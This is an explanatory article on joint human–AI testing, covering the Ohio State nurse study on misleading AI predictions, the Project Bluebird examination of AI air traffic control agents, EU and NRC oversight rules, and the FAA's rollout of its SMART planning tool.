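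These percentages compare participants' performance with AI to their own performance without it. They are not percentages of patients assessed correctly, which could not fall by more than 100%. Neither the article nor the university's account gives the formula, so it is unclear what the 120% decline means. Suppose performance is the gap between the average concern for emergencies and for other patients, and that without AI these averages are 7 and 3. A 50% improvement would widen the gap from 4 points to 6, while a 120% decline would reverse it, leaving participants slightly more worried about the patients who were safe. If the formula instead measures how far ratings were from the ideal, a 120% decline would mean that errors more than doubled, which need not be worse than guessing. Morey and colleagues do report that participants given misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies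 for non-emergencies and vice versa.

Adding annotations to the AI's prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone helped in some cases and harmed in others, as predictions did, but their effect was weaker. Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". A less prominent display might do less harm, but the study did not test one.

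The AI and the nurses also had different strengths, which is when a pair should have the most to gain. The algorithm did poorly on cases that participants found easy without it, but participants lost that advantage because they could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. Morey and colleagues believe this happened because the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, not because participants were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI.

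This looks different from the seven medical data sets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, in which doctors mostly kept their own answers. Committing to a diagnosis first may have protected those doctors from bad advice. Researchers could check this in a joint test by comparing nurses who rate the patient first with nurses who see the prediction immediately.

The study is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain such large effects, but most participants were undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would respond. The researchers did account for differences in clinical experience, and they argue from other studies that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Participants were also reading records and could not see the patient. The researchers chose the cases to cover a wide range of AI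 performance, so the results show how much a very misleading prediction can hurt, but not how often a hospital would encounter one. A hospital would need both figures to decide whether to buy the system.

Morey and colleagues conclude that organisations should test AI together with people, include cases where it excels, struggles and fails, and not rely on patching the failures that a test reveals. A patch can introduce new weaknesses, as Boeing's new autothrottle software did, and no set of tests will find every failure. They would rather organisations used the tests to help people recognise and recover from mistakes that nobody predicted.

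Well-designed systems still need such tests. Rayo, who worked on Jalaeian and colleagues' rules of thumb for design, says a technology that does well on this kind of checklist probably still isn't ready.

The main objection to Joint Activity Testing is that it takes more time, money and expertise than running an algorithm on stored cases, and most of the group's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants. The researchers are writing software and a step-by-step guide to make the testing easier. They report that every technology they tested looked impressive by itself, which put pressure on organisations to deploy it. They also report that the joint tests helped those organisations decide whether to accept the technology, reject it or invest further. They do not report whether the organisations had fewer failures afterwards.

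### An examination for AI controllers

Project Bluebird bases its standard for AI agents on the training of human controllers. NATS trainees start with a five-month course that follows the British regulator's requirements and is the first stage towards a licence. Carvell and colleagues spent a year adapting the course's practical exercises for AI agents, with help from working controllers and instructors.

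An agent can practise on about 30 exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. It then takes three unseen 30-minute examination exercises, as a trainee would. An instructor watches each run, writes a report and marks each area of competence on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor considers all the reports together and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each area. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and one small slip will probably not fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may.

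Trainees are marked on six areas. The agents' examination leaves out two, communication and human factors, and covers the other four. Safety means keeping aircraft apart in a fail-safe way. Controlling covers the skill and timing of instructions, and planning covers whether the agent anticipates future traffic. Coordination means delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed, although the examination fixes those agreements in advance.

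Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the examination in January 2025. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon uses mathematical optimisation to search for efficient routes. Hawk retook the examination in August, after its developers had revised the agent in response to the instructors' comments.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
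| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Both agents failed on safety, so neither passed overall. Yet Falcon never let two aircraft get closer than the legal minimum, and an assessor noted that Hawk also kept aircraft apart throughout. The same assessor listed one unsafe instruction from Hawk and six occasions when it had not ensured separation, leaving the aircraft's safety dependent on a further instruction or on nothing going wrong. A program that counted only losses of separation would have given both agents full marks, which is a strong argument for having experts judge.

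Experts do not always agree, however. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors mark each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The instructors' rankings had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. That is far better than chance, but a borderline candidate could still pass with one instructor and fail with another, which is presumably why an assessor reviews several reports. The instructors were about as consistent when marking agents as when marking trainees.

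The examination shows whether an agent controls traffic in a way that professionals recognise as sound. A controller working with the agent will find it easier to follow and correct if it uses familiar methods. But no controller works with the agent during the examination, so it cannot show whether one would understand the agent's plan, notice an unsafe instruction or take over in time. It also leaves out the areas closest to teamwork. Carvell and colleagues describe human factors for machines as a critical part of their future work and plan to examine other agents, including Mallard, when these are ready.

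Ninety minutes of traffic is also too little to reveal rare failures. The instructors' reports could still be useful in a joint test, because Hawk's solutions on the six occasions when it failed to ensure separation are examples of plausible advice with a hidden weakness. Researchers could present these to controllers as advisories, mixed with Hawk's good solutions and some mediocre ones, and count how many of the six the controllers catch.

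### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act classes many systems used in medicine and critical infrastructure as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

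Under the Act, this was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for uses that the Act lists, such as running critical infrastructure, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Morey and colleagues criticise Article 14 for calling for oversight without examining how AI shapes people's decisions. This is slightly unfair, since the article mentions automation bias, but their main point stands. The article requires a design that enables people to catch mistakes, but it doesn't require a test of whether they do. The nurses in the Ohio State study could have disregarded every prediction. They had the patient's data and, in some conditions, annotations, yet they still followed the AI when it was wrong. Telling people about automation bias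 might help, but a developer could do so without measuring the effect.

The Act affects aviation indirectly, by requiring the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI that performs a safety function. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency goes into more detail in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that forms a team with one. A tool that proposed a turn for AEU666 and left the decision to the controller would count as assistance. It would move towards teaming if it carried out tasks itself under her supervision, or worked out a solution with her and adjusted it as the situation changed.

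Under the guidance on teaming, designers should support a shared awareness of the situation, suitable explanations, and ways to prevent and recover from errors. These aims match the research on joint activity well, but they mainly describe properties of the system, and a display with all of them can still mislead. The experiments suggest that developers should also have to compare how operators perform with and without the system, both when its advice is good and when it is bad.

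The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews how the designers of a control room allocated functions, analysed the operators' tasks, designed the displays and planned the training. Under its review guide, NUREG-0711 (third revision, 2012), the commission also expects a final test called integrated system validation. Trained crews run a realistic simulator through a range of scenarios, including failures of the plant and of its instruments and displays, and the designers compare the results with criteria set beforehand.

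This tests people and equipment as one system under difficult conditions, but it would not necessarily reveal the problem that Morey and colleagues found. A crew may cope well with a blank screen, which is obviously broken, but badly with wrong advice that is presented confidently. Wickens and colleagues made a similar point about the nuclear experiments, in which a valve failed while the computerised procedures kept working. Scenarios for a control room with an AI adviser would need to include wrong advice of varying plausibility, and some crews would need to face the same events without the adviser. Without that comparison, the designers would learn whether performance was acceptable, but not whether the AI had improved it.

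### A planning tool already in service

The FAA is introducing AI into American air traffic management on a large scale. Its new software, SMART, helps plan the flow of traffic but is not used to keep aircraft a safe distance apart. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) explains that SMART predicts congestion from airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and other constraints, so that planners can adjust routes and departure times before aircraft take off. In June 2026, the agency chose Air Space Intelligence to build it under a 12-year, $875 million contract.

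*FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes how specialists in Washington review the tool's analysis and send recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities that handle the affected airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

The company's earlier product suggests how this may work. Alaska Airlines has used it since 2021 to suggest routes to its dispatchers, who make the choice. The airline credits it with saving about a million gallons of fuel a year, according to *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026). The dispatchers were sceptical until they saw results. Some observers doubt that a tool for one airline's dispatchers can scale to all of American airspace.

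The FAA began using SMART for flights around Washington on 21 September 2026. On 10 November, it announced that it was extending the system to all 22 centres that control traffic between airports. By the agency's count, 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help, saving an average of almost 80 gallons of fuel and 10 minutes per flight.

These figures measure efficiency. They do not include how many recommendations managers rejected, how many turned out badly, or whether anyone caught the bad ones. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that more than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA in October to suspend the system until the agency answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards SMART would have to meet before going nationwide. The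 November announcement did not address their questions about testing and training. It came 50 days after the launch, so if the 90-day evaluation began at launch, the FAA decided to expand before the evaluation was finished. Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* had described a plan to start in high-level airspace and expand as the agency validated the process.

The agency may have done tests that it has not published. There is also a reasonable case for holding SMART to a lower standard than a tool that tells controllers how to separate aircraft. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes one participant as saying that the project was not focused on "safety critical functions". If SMART sends a flight on a poor route, the result will usually be a delay, and a controller will still be watching for conflicts.

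But planning affects safety indirectly. If the software underestimates a storm and planners route many flights through the same gap, a controller may suddenly have more aircraft than she can comfortably handle. The chain of reviewers should catch some of these errors. However, having several reviewers could also make each one less careful, if the specialists expect the local manager to spot problems and the manager assumes that two offices have already looked for them.

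A joint test of SMART would be fairly easy to arrange, because planners' decisions can be replayed from records without risk to aircraft. The FAA could choose a mix of past days when the software's forecast was accurate, slightly wrong or badly wrong, and have planners and local managers work through them with and without its recommendations. The results would show how much the software helps when its forecast is accurate, and how often planners and managers stop a bad plan before it reaches a controller.
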